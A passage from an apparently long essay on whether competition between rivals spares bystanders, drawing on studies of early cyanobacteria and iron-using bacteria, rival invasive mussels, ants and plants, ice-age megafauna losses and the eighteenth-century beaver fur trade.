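Ozaki, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere*, tested whether iron users could have competed so well. They grew a living strain, KB01, from Kabuno Bay in East Africa, in water containing iron and a radioactive form of phosphate, and took samples for 88 hours. The strain kept growing after dissolved phosphate fell below 4 billionths of a mole per litre, apparently by using phosphate stuck to rust. Its genome contains genes for collecting phosphate when it is scarce, and comparison with its relatives suggests that their common ancestor had them too.

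The strain's relatives can also photosynthesise in very dim light. Since phosphate in the open sea comes mostly from below, bacteria that live deeper can take it up before it reaches cyanobacteria near the surface. In Ozaki and colleagues' model of a column of seawater, the iron-using bacteria take up phosphate until they run out of iron, and only the remaining phosphate reaches the cyanobacteria.

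Ozaki and colleagues then put this competition into a model of the whole ocean, where the outcome depends on the ratio of iron to phosphate in deep water. At a ratio of 100, oxygen settles at about 1 per cent of today's level. Near 400, the iron users almost shut out cyanobacteria. Below about 20, oxygen spreads downwards and removes the iron, more phosphate becomes available, and oxygen keeps rising to much higher levels. They estimate that the ratio was between 700 and 2,000 before the Great Oxidation Event and about a tenth of that afterwards. At the earlier ratios, competition could have kept the air almost free of oxygen even if volcanic gases had absorbed none.

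That is evidence only that competition could have caused the delay. The estimates of iron and phosphate in the ancient deep sea are rough. The model also treats the ratio of iron to phosphate as fixed, though Ozaki and colleagues acknowledge that rising oxygen would have changed it. Still, living cyanobacteria give the idea some support. Olejarz and colleagues point out that cyanobacteria do poorly in sunlit water without oxygen, where bacteria that don't split water usually dominate.

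Nobody knows how long the delay lasted, because the age of oxygen-making photosynthesis is uncertain. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* mentions chemical signs of it up to 600 million years before the Great Oxidation Event, but the oldest body fossils interpreted as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old. Genetic dating in *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* puts the first oxygen-making cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago. If the later date is right, the delay was perhaps 100 million years, though Ozaki and colleagues cite evidence that would make it several times longer.

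This history complicates the analogy. Two groups competed for the same nutrient and had opposite effects on the environment, and so may have protected other organisms for a very long time. But once the iron users began to lose, each gain by cyanobacteria meant more oxygen and less iron, which weakened the iron users further. The protection also depended on iron and phosphate from the Earth's interior and continents, and these supplies changed for reasons that had little to do with the competition.

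### Competition among cyanobacteria

Cyanobacteria also compete with one another. In today's oceans, strains that can use nitrogen from the air often outcompete those that can't, according to *Nutrient Acquisition and the Metabolic Potential of Photoferrotrophic Chlorobi*. Both kinds release oxygen, so their rivalry fits the analogy.

Olejarz and colleagues treat cyanobacteria as a single population, but their equations can be extended to two strains that differ only in how fast they reproduce. Suppose the reproduction rate, c, is 5 for one strain and 10 for the other. The faster strain can live on half as much phosphate, so it displaces the slower one. Once no other microbes compete with cyanobacteria, this displacement hardly changes how much oxygen they release, because the slower strain would take up 79.8 of every 80 units of phosphate supplied and the faster one would take up 79.9.

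Competition has a bigger effect on when oxygen appears. With b = 80, the slower strain couldn't spread until the iron supply fell to 84.8, and oxygen would then rise gradually. The faster strain can spread once the supply falls to 89.9, and oxygen then rises suddenly. Competition among cyanobacteria therefore barely changes the final output of oxygen, but it can make the rise happen earlier and make it harder to reverse.

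The early history of c is unknown, but Olejarz and colleagues doubt that it rose very much, because modern cyanobacteria still do badly where iron or sulfide is plentiful. Some cyanobacteria can also stop releasing oxygen in water that contains hydrogen sulfide, by shutting down the machinery that splits water and taking electrons from the sulfide instead. A strain that did this would have opposed the others' effect on oxygen, but only where sulfide was available.

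### Was there a mass extinction?

Oxygen damages cells that lack defences against it, and most microbes before the event lived without oxygen. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, infer from these two facts that a mass extinction was highly likely, but they admit that evidence for one "remains scant". They cite large disturbances in the carbon cycle, which often accompany biological crises but don't show how many kinds of microbe died out.

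Other writers are more confident, and *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. But it says oxygen rose to around 150 millimetres of mercury, close to today's level. Olejarz and colleagues give a range of 1 to 10 per cent of today's level, or about 2 to 16 millimetres. That much oxygen could still have killed many unprotected cells, but it would not have penetrated as far into mud and deep water.

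Hahn, Farag and colleagues (2022), in *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue*, looked for traces of Earth's oxygenation in a living community. At Zodletone spring in Oklahoma, water rich in hydrogen sulfide keeps the sediment free of oxygen, while air reaches the water above. They recovered 516 distinct genomes from the sediment, about two-thirds of them from families that were new to science or had very few known genomes. They recovered only 114 from the water, mostly from well-known groups. They interpret the difference as showing what oxygen did to life on the early Earth, which they describe as arguably the most profound extinction ever.

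The spring is better evidence that oxygen restricts where such microbes can live than that it drove any of them extinct, since every lineage found in the sediment has survived. The mud also differs from the water in more than oxygen, and Hahn and colleagues credit some of its diversity to its unusual range of sulfur compounds. Their measure of rarity depends on how many genomes a database holds, which partly reflects where biologists have looked.

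### When bacteria adapted to oxygen

*A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* (Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues, 2025) uses the DNA of living bacteria to estimate when their ancestors began to live with oxygen. An earlier version, *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event* (2023), describes the method. The researchers built a family tree from 1,007 genomes. They also trained a computer program to predict from a species' genes whether it could grow in oxygen, using species for which experiments had already shown the answer. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

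Next they worked out which genes the ancestors at each fork in the tree probably had, and ran the program on those. Reconstructed genomes contain mistakes, so they tested the program on deliberately corrupted data. Its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even with an error rate of 50 per cent. A separate method, which used small differences in proteins that all bacteria share, gave the same result as the program for 90 per cent of the ancestors.

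To date the tree, Davín and colleagues needed reference points of known age, but bacteria leave few fossils. Mitochondria and chloroplasts, structures inside the cells of plants and other complex organisms, descend from bacteria, so the fossils of complex organisms helped to date parts of the tree. The researchers also used the Great Oxidation Event. They assumed that bacteria that could grow in oxygen were unlikely to be older than the event, but allowed strong evidence to override this assumption.

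The 2023 version found 84 switches to life with oxygen, 68 of them after the Great Oxidation Event, and inferred that 38 of 49 bacterial phyla, the broadest divisions of bacteria, began without the ability to live with oxygen. The published paper likewise concludes that most phyla adapted after the event. University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* reports that at least three lineages adapted earlier, one of them nearly 900 million years before the event. That lineage included the ancestors of cyanobacteria, which may have been able to use traces of oxygen before they could make it.

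The assumption about dates partly determines the conclusion. In the 2023 version, adding it lowered the estimated ages of the phyla by 380 million years on average. Davín and colleagues checked the assumption using genes that had moved from one lineage to another, which can happen only between lineages alive at the same time. The dates fitted these transfers better with the assumption than without it. This is useful support for the assumption, but the result still depends on it.

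Philip Hugenholtz, one of Davín's co-authors, told The Scientist (*Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth's Oxygen Boom*) that he would like to see the work repeated with more data. Liao, Chen and colleagues, in *Noncanonical genetic markers resolve the pre-GOE emergence of aerobic bacteria* (2026), have since applied a different program to 80,787 genomes. They also find that some bacteria lived with oxygen before the Great Oxidation Event, but they date the first to about 2.7 billion years ago, roughly half a billion years later than Davín and colleagues. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* contradicts both studies on a narrower point, dating the enzymes that bacteria use to breathe oxygen to after the event.

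The dispute bears on whether any organisms were removing oxygen early on. *Bioavailability of Metal Ions and Evolutionary Adaptation* suggests that early oxygen-breathing microbes helped keep oxygen levels low. If the enzymes came later, microbes would have removed little oxygen this way before the rise. Oxygen-breathing microbes also need the gas they remove, which limits how far they can be expected to lower its level.

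Bystander lineages could still come to benefit from the change by acquiring genes for living with oxygen. Davín and colleagues found that these genes spread from one lineage to another over hundreds of millions of years.

After the event, lineages that could live with oxygen branched into new ones faster than other lineages did. The 2023 version attributes this partly to new habitats for oxygen users and partly to the extinction of early anaerobes (microbes that live without oxygen). Genomes can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a lineage that died out completely left no descendants to sequence. Ancient DNA won't help either. When Hahn and colleagues published their study in 2022, the oldest DNA sequenced was about 1.2 million years old, less than a thousandth of the age needed.

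### Where the anaerobes survived

Many anaerobes survived because oxygen did not reach everywhere. According to *Bioavailability of Metal Ions and Evolutionary Adaptation*, the first rise in oxygen changed the atmosphere but did not affect the oceans until a second rise, 0.8 to 0.6 billion years ago. Olejarz and colleagues include the surface of the sea in the first rise, but the deep ocean remained a huge refuge for more than a billion years.

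Conditions changed most in shallow, sunlit water. *Granick revisited* argues that cyanobacteria displaced other photosynthetic bacteria there, pushing them into deeper water and the lower layers of microbial mats. The cyanobacteria above them then absorbed much of the light. The iron users could still compete wherever light reached water without oxygen, but *Inhibition of phototrophic iron oxidation by nitric oxide in ferruginous environments* notes that such places would have shrunk as oxygen rose. *Photoferrotrophy* reports that iron users still live in some iron-rich lakes, where their ecological role is minor.

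Liao and colleagues find that anaerobes remained diverse throughout the Earth's oxygenation, and their program classed nearly half of the genomes it examined as anaerobic. The 2023 version of Davín and colleagues' study found signs that some lineages returned to life without oxygen in roughly the last 200 million years, perhaps in new refuges such as animal guts and rotting plants, although its evolutionary tree has few branches for that period.

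The safest conclusion about harm is that anaerobes lost much of the Earth's surface as habitat. Some lineages very probably died out too, but no one knows what fraction. The rise in oxygen also made other kinds of life possible, since the great majority of organisms with complex cells, including animals, need it.

### Oxygen and ice

Oxygen may also have harmed microbes that were never exposed to it, by helping to cause ice ages. Several severe ice ages occurred at about the time oxygen rose, and in some of them ice came close to the equator. Watson reports that geologists have had trouble establishing whether the rise of oxygen or the ice ages came first, but that recent work favours oxygen.

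The likely connection is methane, a strong greenhouse gas. *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* explains that methane would have become scarcer as oxygen increased, and that oxygen itself does little to warm the planet. Algeo and Shen emphasise the burial of dead matter, which increased as cyanobacteria spread, removing carbon dioxide from the air and cooling the climate. Either way, ice would have stressed both cyanobacteria and other organisms, including anaerobes in places oxygen did not reach.

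The cold makes it harder to test whether oxygen caused an extinction. Even if geologists found signs of a great loss of microbes in rocks of this age, they would have to separate the effects of oxygen poisoning from those of ice. They also can't tell a sudden die-off from a slow replacement using dates that differ by 100 million years. And they have no second Earth where a single strain of cyanobacteria grew without rivals, so any estimate of the effect of rivalry has to come from models and living microbes.

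## Field surveys and experiments: invasive species that compete with each other

Unlike geologists, ecologists who study invasive species can often compare how native species are doing in fields with one invader, its rival, both or neither. An invader can do great damage without a rival, as the brown tree snake did to the birds of Guam and the Nile perch did to the cichlid fish of Lake Victoria. But ships and trade keep moving species around, and many habitats now contain several competing invaders.

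### Zebra and quagga mussels

Zebra and quagga mussels are closely related freshwater mussels from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas. Both reached the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s, probably in the ballast water of ships. They feed by filtering water for plankton, the tiny drifting organisms that support most other animals in a lake. Each mussel is only a few centimetres long, but *Will the Displacement of Zebra Mussels by Quagga Mussels Increase Water Clarity* reports that they sometimes reach densities above 10,000 per square metre.

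Zebra mussels spread faster at first. They were common across the Great Lakes by 1993, according to *Zebra or quagga mussel dominance depends on trade-offs between growth and defense*, but quagga mussels eventually become dominant in most lakes. *Competitive Replacement of Invasive Congeners May Relax Impact on Native Species* reviews the likely reasons. Quagga mussels breed earlier, and they can keep growing where food is so scarce that zebra mussels lose weight. Their ability to grow on less food fits Tilman's R* rule, in which the consumer that can survive on less food displaces the other and leaves less food behind.

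Quagga mussels can also live in more parts of a deep lake. Zebra mussels mostly stay in the warm shallows, while quagga mussels can cover soft mud all the way down to the cold bottom. Karatayev, Karatayev and colleagues (2026), in *Larger lakes are hit harder and longer by Dreissena invasion*, compared 18 lakes in North America and Europe. Both species had invaded 14 of them, and quagga mussels dominated in all 14. In Lakes Michigan, Huron and Ontario, competition almost eliminated zebra mussels, but the average weight of mussels, including their shells, rose about eighteenfold, from 22 grams per square metre when zebra mussels were at their peak to 403 grams when quagga mussels were at theirs.

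Most of the 18 lakes changed in similar ways after the mussels arrived. The water became clearer in 15 of them. Chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, fell in 15 of the 17 lakes with data. Animal plankton declined in 12 of 13, and phosphorus in 11 of 15. The water cleared largely because the mussels ate food that other animals need, though the change may look like an improvement.

The order in which the mussels arrived helps separate their effects. In shallow lakes that only zebra mussels had invaded, the plankton partly recovered after 8 to 15 years. Where quagga mussels followed, the recovery stopped and the plankton declined again. In Lake Simcoe, a deeper lake in Canada, the algae recovered about ten years after zebra mussels arrived, declined when quagga mussels arrived, and partly recovered again about 12 years later.

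Governments had been cutting the flow of nutrients into the Great Lakes, which would also reduce plankton. Karatayev and colleagues acknowledge that this could help explain why those lakes show no clear recovery after more than 30 years. But a natural experiment in Seneca Lake, New York, suggests that the mussels themselves reduce plankton. After both species invaded, the water became twice as clear and chlorophyll fell almost sixfold. Both trends reversed after many of the mussels died in 1998.

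Zebra mussels came first to all 18 lakes, so none of the lakes shows what quagga mussels would have done alone. The long-term result is probably close to that, since few zebra mussels remain in most of the lakes. If so, competition between the two species had little lasting effect on the plankton, and the lakes would have been better off if quagga mussels, the stronger competitor, had never arrived.

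### Phosphorus, fish and native mussels

Phosphorus is the nutrient that limits growth in the Great Lakes. The mussels take it in with their food and store it in their flesh and shells. *Benthic invaders control the phosphorus cycle in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem* (2021) calculated how much phosphorus enters, leaves and moves around the lakes, and found that the quagga mussel is its main regulator in every Great Lake except Superior. The amount available to other organisms now depends more on whether the mussels are growing or dying than on how much phosphorus flows in from the land.

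This has made the lakes harder to manage. Sergei Katsev, one of the researchers behind the phosphorus budget, told Michigan Public (2021) that the effects of controlling phosphorus pollution may take decades to appear and might be small compared with the fluctuations the mussels cause. Getting rid of the mussels quickly could cause a new problem, because a mass die-off would release a great deal of phosphorus back into the water. *A global synthesis of ecosystem services* cites research in Lake Huron in which the two mussels reduced the growth of algae by capturing phosphorus, which in turn affected fish and the animals that eat algae.

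Habitat destruction and other causes were already harming native mussels before zebra mussels arrived. *Multiple invasions decimate the most imperiled freshwater invertebrates* reports that over 75 per cent of North American species in their main family, the unionids, are vulnerable, threatened, endangered or extinct. Zebra mussels made things worse by attaching themselves to the natives' shells, often in large numbers. Quagga mussels do this much less, and as they replaced zebra mussels in the lower Great Lakes, the number of invaders attached to native mussels there fell to almost a tenth of its early-1990s level, according to *Competitive Replacement of Invasive Congeners May Relax Impact on Native Species*.

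The competition between zebra and quagga mussels left less plankton in the open water, but it also gave native mussels some relief, because quagga mussels prevailed and they happen to attach to native mussels' shells less often. Native mussels would not have had this relief if zebra mussels had prevailed. They have not necessarily recovered, however, because they also feed by filtering water, and quagga mussels compete with them for food.

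### Invasive ants

The two mussels compete mainly for food and space. Ants of different species often kill each other, so they are a better test of whether fighting between invaders protects other species.

Hu, Bogar and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Single and Multiple Co‐Existing Invasive Species*, trapped ants at 24 sites in Hong Kong. Sixteen sites had one invasive species (four sites for each of four species), four had two, and four had none. Diversity at the sites with one invader differed significantly from diversity at the uninvaded sites, but diversity at the sites with two invaders did not, which might mean that the invaders were holding each other back. However, only three sites had the main pair, red imported fire ants and yellow crazy ants, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Counts from individual traps also weaken that interpretation, because in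 the wet season the combination of these two ants was associated with fewer native species and individuals.

Hu, Bogar and colleagues also fitted a formula to the diversity of ants in each trap. If F and Y are the shares of fire ants and yellow crazy ants among all the ants caught, the change in diversity compared with a trap without invaders is

-0.88F - 0.85Y + 2.66FY

The first two terms represent the harm done by each invader, and the last represents the relief when they occur together. If fire ants make up 40 per cent of the catch and there are no yellow crazy ants, the result is -0.35. If yellow crazy ants make up another 40 per cent, it is -0.27. By this formula, the two invaders together do slightly less harm than fire ants alone, so their effects cancel in the sense used for the woodcutting armies. Hu, Bogar and colleagues calculate that some mixtures even leave diversity higher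 than in uninvaded traps, but the formula gives that result only if the two shares total more than 100 per cent, which is impossible. They also describe the balance between the invaders as fragile.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal asymmetry and density-dependent behavioural shifts drive competitive displacement*, watched a balance of this kind collapse between red imported fire ants and a smaller species, the little fire ant, in Guangdong, China. In August 2024 they surveyed 48 plots in Shantou. Native ants had almost vanished from the 18 plots that had only little fire ants. The two invaders together were doing less damage than that. In the 12 plots that had both, natives were scarce but no scarcer than in the 15 plots that had only red fire ants.

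A single survey can't show why. The red fire ants may have been holding the little fire ants back, or the little fire ants may have reached those plots more recently and not had time to multiply. So Chen and colleagues also followed ten plots for a year in Enping, where little fire ants were newly established. Neither invader gained a lasting lead for months, but from June 2025 the little fire ants took over and nearly eliminated the red fire ants. Native ants declined steeply in the plots with both invaders but held steady in uninvaded plots and in plots with only red fire ants.

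Only two of the Enping plots had both invaders, and none had little fire ants alone. The rivalry may have delayed the native ants' decline, but the length of any delay can't be estimated from these plots.

Laboratory fights suggest how the takeover happened. When the researchers put one worker of each species in a dish, the red fire ant usually attacked and the little fire ant played dead, which usually saved it. Fewer than 15 per cent of lone little fire ants died within an hour, even against eight attackers, while almost all workers of a native species of similar size died. Little fire ants stopped playing dead when they outnumbered their opponents. Eight of them killed a lone red fire ant within an hour more than 90 per cent of the time.

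In Daisyworld, feedback keeps both kinds of daisy alive, but the ants had nothing like it. The little fire ants survived by playing dead while they were rare. Once they were common, each gain in numbers made it easier for them to kill the remaining red fire ants. Competition from the red fire ants restrained the little fire ants only until the red fire ants were gone.

Similarly, in the southern United States, tawny crazy ants from South America have displaced red imported fire ants. Hu, Bogar and colleagues cite this as a rivalry between invaders that may have helped native species. But the original study, by LeBrun, Abbott and Gilbert (2013), is titled *Imported crazy ant displaces imported fire ant, reduces and homogenizes grassland ant and arthropod assemblages*. The grassland lost one invader, and its communities of ants and other arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders,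 still became poorer and more uniform.

### Adding up the damage

These cases might be unusual, so syntheses of many studies are useful. In *Interactions among multiple invasive animals*, Jackson (2015) collected experiments that had measured native species under four conditions: with no invader, with each of two invaders separately, and with both. For each experiment, Jackson compared the sum of the two separate effects with the joint effect, which gave 45 comparisons from 15 papers.

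On average, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects by 0.8 standard deviations, a substantial gap. Yet the effects were additive in 58 per cent of the individual comparisons, while the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 38 per cent and larger in 4 per cent. These findings are compatible because Jackson classed a result as additive unless it differed clearly from the sum, so a small experiment with noisy results would usually count as additive. Averaging across experiments can reveal a tendency that most of them were too small to detect individually.

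*A global synthesis of the ecological effects of co‐invasions*, by Ahmad, Lone and colleagues, found the same pattern in a larger collection that included plants, with 256 effect sizes from 36 studies. The mean joint effect was less than the sum of the separate effects, and additive results were the most common.

Ecologists call a joint effect "antagonistic" when it is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but such an effect can still leave native animals worse off than either invader would alone. Suppose that one invader alone reduces the number of native animals by 30 per cent, another alone reduces it by 20 per cent, and the two together reduce it by 40 per cent. The joint effect is antagonistic because the loss is less than 50 per cent, yet it is larger than the loss from either invader alone. The natives would be better off with both invaders than with the more harmful one alone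 only if the joint loss were below 30 per cent.

| Joint loss of natives | Compared with the sum (50%) | Compared with the worse invader alone (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Equal: additive | Larger |
| 40% | Smaller: antagonistic | Larger |
| 30% | Smaller: antagonistic | Equal |
| 25% | Smaller: antagonistic | Smaller: cancelling |

Even when two invaders have no effect on each other, their joint toll can be less than the sum of their separate tolls, because an animal killed by one cannot also be killed by the other. If the first invader kills 30 of 100 natives and the second kills 20 per cent of the remaining 70, the total is 44, not 50. The gap is much larger when both invaders kill a large share of the natives. Two predators that kill 70 and 60 per cent on their own would together kill 88 per cent if they hunted independently. Adding the separate losses gives 130 per cent, so the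 result would look strongly antagonistic even though only 12 natives in 100 had survived.

Jackson offers two related explanations. Both invaders may harm the same sensitive species, leaving little for the second to destroy, or their joint effect may match that of the more damaging invader. The natives gain nothing from the rivalry in either case. Jackson warns that conservationists may have to control both invaders before the natives can recover.

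It would be more useful to know how often the joint effect was smaller than that of the worse invader alone. Jackson didn't count this. Clear cases would almost certainly be among the 38 per cent that fell short of the sum, but their share of that group is unknown.

*Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time* (Ballari et al., 2016) comes closer to an answer by comparing how native species did with two invasive vertebrates and with only one, using 128 observations from eight studies. On average, the natives did slightly worse with only one invader. This is evidence of cancelling, and the best support in these syntheses for the idea that rival invaders can protect other species.

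The difference was small, at 0.13 standard deviations for fish and 0.25 for mammals. The sample was also narrow, since fish made up 93 of the 128 observations and most pairs consisted of two carnivores. Ballari et al. suggest that two predators may spend energy competing with each other, and that removing one frees the other to eat more native prey. They don't expect this to hold for every kind of invader, and they think removing one probably does help the natives in some cases.

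A predator that eats an invader can give more lasting relief than a competitor. Chen and colleagues describe how the warty comb jelly, a jellyfish-like animal, invaded the Black Sea and devastated the native plankton and the anchovy fishery. Another comb jelly, which eats the first, later arrived by accident. It heavily suppressed the earlier invader and eased the pressure on native species. Like otters that protect kelp, it hunted the animal doing the damage.

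### Do invaders help or hinder each other?

Ecologists have two opposing ideas about what happens when invaders meet. In 1999, Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed the invasional meltdown hypothesis, that invaders help each other survive and spread, and so make things worse for native species. The other idea, invasional interference, is that invaders hold each other back.

The textbook example of meltdown comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where yellow crazy ants feed on a sugary liquid that invasive scale insects produce. Chen and colleagues describe how this partnership supported huge colonies of ants, which killed the island's red crabs and transformed the forest floor. The case shows how invaders that benefit each other can do more damage, which isn't quite the same problem as the one rivals pose.

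Plants are a better test, because neighbouring plants usually compete for light, water and nutrients. *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined 4,415 observations from 122 experiments. On average, non-native plants performed 18 per cent worse alongside other non-native species than alone or with their own species. However, only 18 per cent of the observations showed clear competition, while 12 per cent showed one plant clearly helping another. The other 70 per cent showed no clear effect, but as in Jackson's synthesis, many of these may be real effects that the experiments were too small to detect.

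Meltdown therefore doesn't seem to be the usual outcome among plants, but interference is fairly weak too. Most of the observations came from experiments that replaced some of a plant's own species with another, so they measured only the competition a rival adds beyond what any neighbour would cause. With that reservation, an 18 per cent loss is well short of the 50 per cent at which two equal rivals would together do no more damage than one alone.

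Invasive plants appear to harm native plants much more than they harm each other. An earlier review by Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), which He and colleagues quote, concluded that "non-native plants were always bad neighbors" for natives. In experiments that He and colleagues also cite, seven of nine invasive species strongly suppressed native plants. If this is typical, invaders that compete with each other suffer less from the competition than the native species around them do.

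In the experiments that measured native plants, the natives did worse as the number of invading species rose. But He and colleagues found no significant link between how the invaders affected each other and how the natives fared. Relatively few studies had measured both, so the analysis could have missed a weak link. Still, we would expect this result from the theory, since two plants can harm or help each other and still both take what a third plant needs.

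*Invasive plant richness and abundance synergistically amplify co-invasion success* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which invaders did much more harm when they came from more species. The researchers planted 48 native seedlings of eight species in each of 176 containers. They added 12, 24 or 48 invasive seedlings from one, two or three species to most of the containers and left the rest without invaders for comparison. All three invasive species belong to the daisy family. After about five months, the researchers cut, dried and weighed all the plants.

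The experiment kept the total number of invaders the same whether they belonged to one species or three, which separated the effect of more invading species from the effect of more plants. Single species had little effect on the natives. Mixtures had a much larger effect, sharply reducing the weight of native plants, especially when there were many invaders. Adding up the effects of single species would not have predicted this.

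Hu, Guo and colleagues regard this as evidence of meltdown, because the invaders grew as well as expected or better when mixed. But they based the expected growth on containers where each invader grew only with its own species. A plant can grow better among other species because they compete with it less than its own kind does. The three invaders might still be rivals, like the two plants in the earlier example that together used up more of the soil's nutrients than either did alone.

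A field study on a Danube island in Serbia found a much smaller extra loss of native species where several invaders grew together. For *The Impact of Multiple Species Invasion on Soil and Plant Communities* (2022), Vujanović, Losapio and colleagues counted plants in 20 plots. Plots with all three of the island's main invasive trees and shrubs had 22 per cent fewer native species than uninvaded plots, while those with only the most damaging of the three had 17 per cent fewer. With four plots of each kind, that difference could easily be chance. The plots may also have differed before the invaders arrived, although the researchers chose ones with similar soil, elevation and history.

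### What the samples leave out

Most of the plant experiments that He and colleagues collected lasted less than a year, but invasions can take decades, and the results can change along the way. In the Great Lakes, quagga mussels took 20 to 28 years to reach peak biomass. In Guangdong, a single-day survey of ants would have suggested that the two invaders were protecting the natives, but a year of monitoring suggested that the protection was temporary. Short studies are therefore likely to end before one rival has won. They can also miss later improvements, such as the partial recovery of plankton in lakes with zebra mussels.

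The studies also cover a small and uneven selection of species. Of Jackson's 45 comparisons, 43 came from lakes, rivers or the sea. Most experiments with plants involved only two invaders, but He and colleagues found several invasive plants growing together in about 39 per cent of the invaded plots they surveyed in central China. Larger groups may have different effects. In experiments with eight or more non-native species, the plants did much better together than pairs did, but there are too few such experiments to put much weight on this.

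A more basic problem is that ecologists mostly study invaders that have already succeeded. An established invader may sometimes prevent another from establishing itself, and unless someone records the failed arrival, studies of joint effects will miss it. Rivalry could limit further damage most by blocking new invaders in this way. In the experiments that He and colleagues reviewed, plants that arrived after their competitors suffered clear competition in 33 per cent of observations, compared with 5 per cent for plants that arrived first.

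There is also a bias in the other direction, because the most sensitive native species may have died out before anyone began counting. A second invader would then look less harmful than it would have been in an untouched habitat. Even where an established invader keeps out a worse one, native species still have to live with the established one.

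## Archaeological and historical evidence: human rivalry and the loss of other species

People have wiped out many other species and have competed with one another throughout their history, but this doesn't show that competition caused the extinctions. One peaceful nation of hunters might kill as many mammoths as a hundred hostile bands. To learn whether rivalry makes the damage worse, we need cases in which people hunted the same kind of animal with more competition in some places or periods than in others. Prehistory provides almost no such cases, but the fur trade and whaling provide several, with written records of what the hunters took.

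### The large mammals of the last ice age

Between 130,000 and 11,700 years ago, the world lost about 101 of its 150 genera of land animals weighing 44 kilograms or more, according to *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* (2021). A genus is a group of closely related species. The losses included mammoths and mastodons. Most researchers now accept that humans contributed, but they disagree about how much.

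*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a 2024 review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues, argues that humans were the main cause. Where no earlier human relatives had lived, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were severe in those places and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. The timing of the extinctions also varied widely between regions, which a worldwide change in climate would not easily explain. People were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia as early as 45,000 years ago, so they were able to kill large game.

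Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, studied large animal species that are still alive. An animal inherits one copy of its DNA from each parent, and in a small population the two copies tend to be more alike because the parents share recent ancestors. Geneticists can therefore estimate the size of ancestral populations from the DNA of living animals. Bergman and colleagues linked the population declines they found to the spread of our species rather than to climate. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about the species that died out.

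The evidence that climate caused extinctions is better in North America, where the ice age was ending as people spread. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, reasoned that if hunting was responsible, the animals should have declined as the human population grew. They estimated both populations from radiocarbon dates, assuming that periods with more dated remains had more people or animals. Three of their cases pointed to hunting, and five were consistent with the effects of climate change.

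Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, objected that this method confuses real changes in population with uncertainty about the age of each bone. In their own analysis, the declines correlated with changes in climate and not with human population growth. This result doesn't rule out hunting as a cause, because a slow-breeding species can decline for centuries under light but steady hunting, even if the number of hunters stays the same. The global pattern still suggests that people were the main cause, but climate may have been the deciding factor for some North American species.

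None of these studies measures competition among people. Radiocarbon dates give a rough idea of how many people lived in a region, but not how many groups they formed or how well those groups got on. Rivalry could have either increased or reduced hunting. A band that expected its neighbours to kill a herd had a reason to kill it first, but hunters who feared an ambush may have stayed out of the land between hostile groups, which would have given game a refuge. The geography also fits poorly with rivalry as an explanation, since the worst losses came in the regions people had settled most recently, where the first arrivals presumably had fewer neighbours to compete with than people in Africa did.

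### Beaver hunting with one buyer and with two

For two centuries, European hatters made their best felt from the soft underfur of beavers. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm granted a royal charter in 1670, bought pelts at trading posts around Hudson Bay. Native hunters caught the beavers and either took the pelts to the posts themselves or sold them to Native middlemen who took them there. French traders travelled inland and bought furs from some of the same people.

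*Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993) compared the lands that supplied three Hudson's Bay Company posts between 1700 and 1763. It found that beaver were overhunted around Fort Albany and York Factory, which faced French competition, but not around Fort Churchill, which did not.

The prices the company paid suggest why. In a later summary of their work, Carlos and Lewis describe an index of what hunters received in European goods for their furs. At Albany, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732, when European fur prices were rising and an important French trader, la Vérendrye, entered the region. At York, it jumped in 1738, the year he set up a post in the lands that supplied York. Prices kept rising at both Albany and York.

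At first, hunters responded by bringing in more beaver. Then the number of pelts received at Albany fell from nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749 to fewer than 6,000 in 1756 and 3,600 in 1770. At York, the average fell from 34,300 a year from 1740 to 1743 to 18,000 in the 1750s and 15,500 in the 1760s.

Nobody counted the living beavers, so Carlos and Lewis estimated their numbers with a standard equation for an animal population under hunting:

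change in population = aX - bX² - H

Here X is the number of animals, H is the number that hunters take in a year and a is the fastest rate at which the population can grow. The term bX² represents crowding, which slows growth as the population approaches the limit the land can support. Suppose that the land can support 100,000 beavers and that a is 0.3, which makes b 0.000003. A population of 50,000 then adds 7,500 a year, which is the most that hunters can take indefinitely. A population of 25,000 adds only 5,625, so if hunters still take 7,500, it shrinks faster every year.

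Until the 1730s, the beaver population in Carlos and Lewis's simulations was near the level that gives the largest sustainable harvest. It then fell to about half that level, which corresponds to the drop from 50,000 to 25,000 in the example.

At Churchill, the Hudson's Bay Company was the only buyer. *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999) reports that rising prices in Europe had little effect on what the company paid there, and that hunters did not deplete the beaver. A sole buyer can keep its price low and expect to buy next year the pelts it doesn't buy now. At Albany and York, where the French competed for furs, a low price would have sent the pelts to them.

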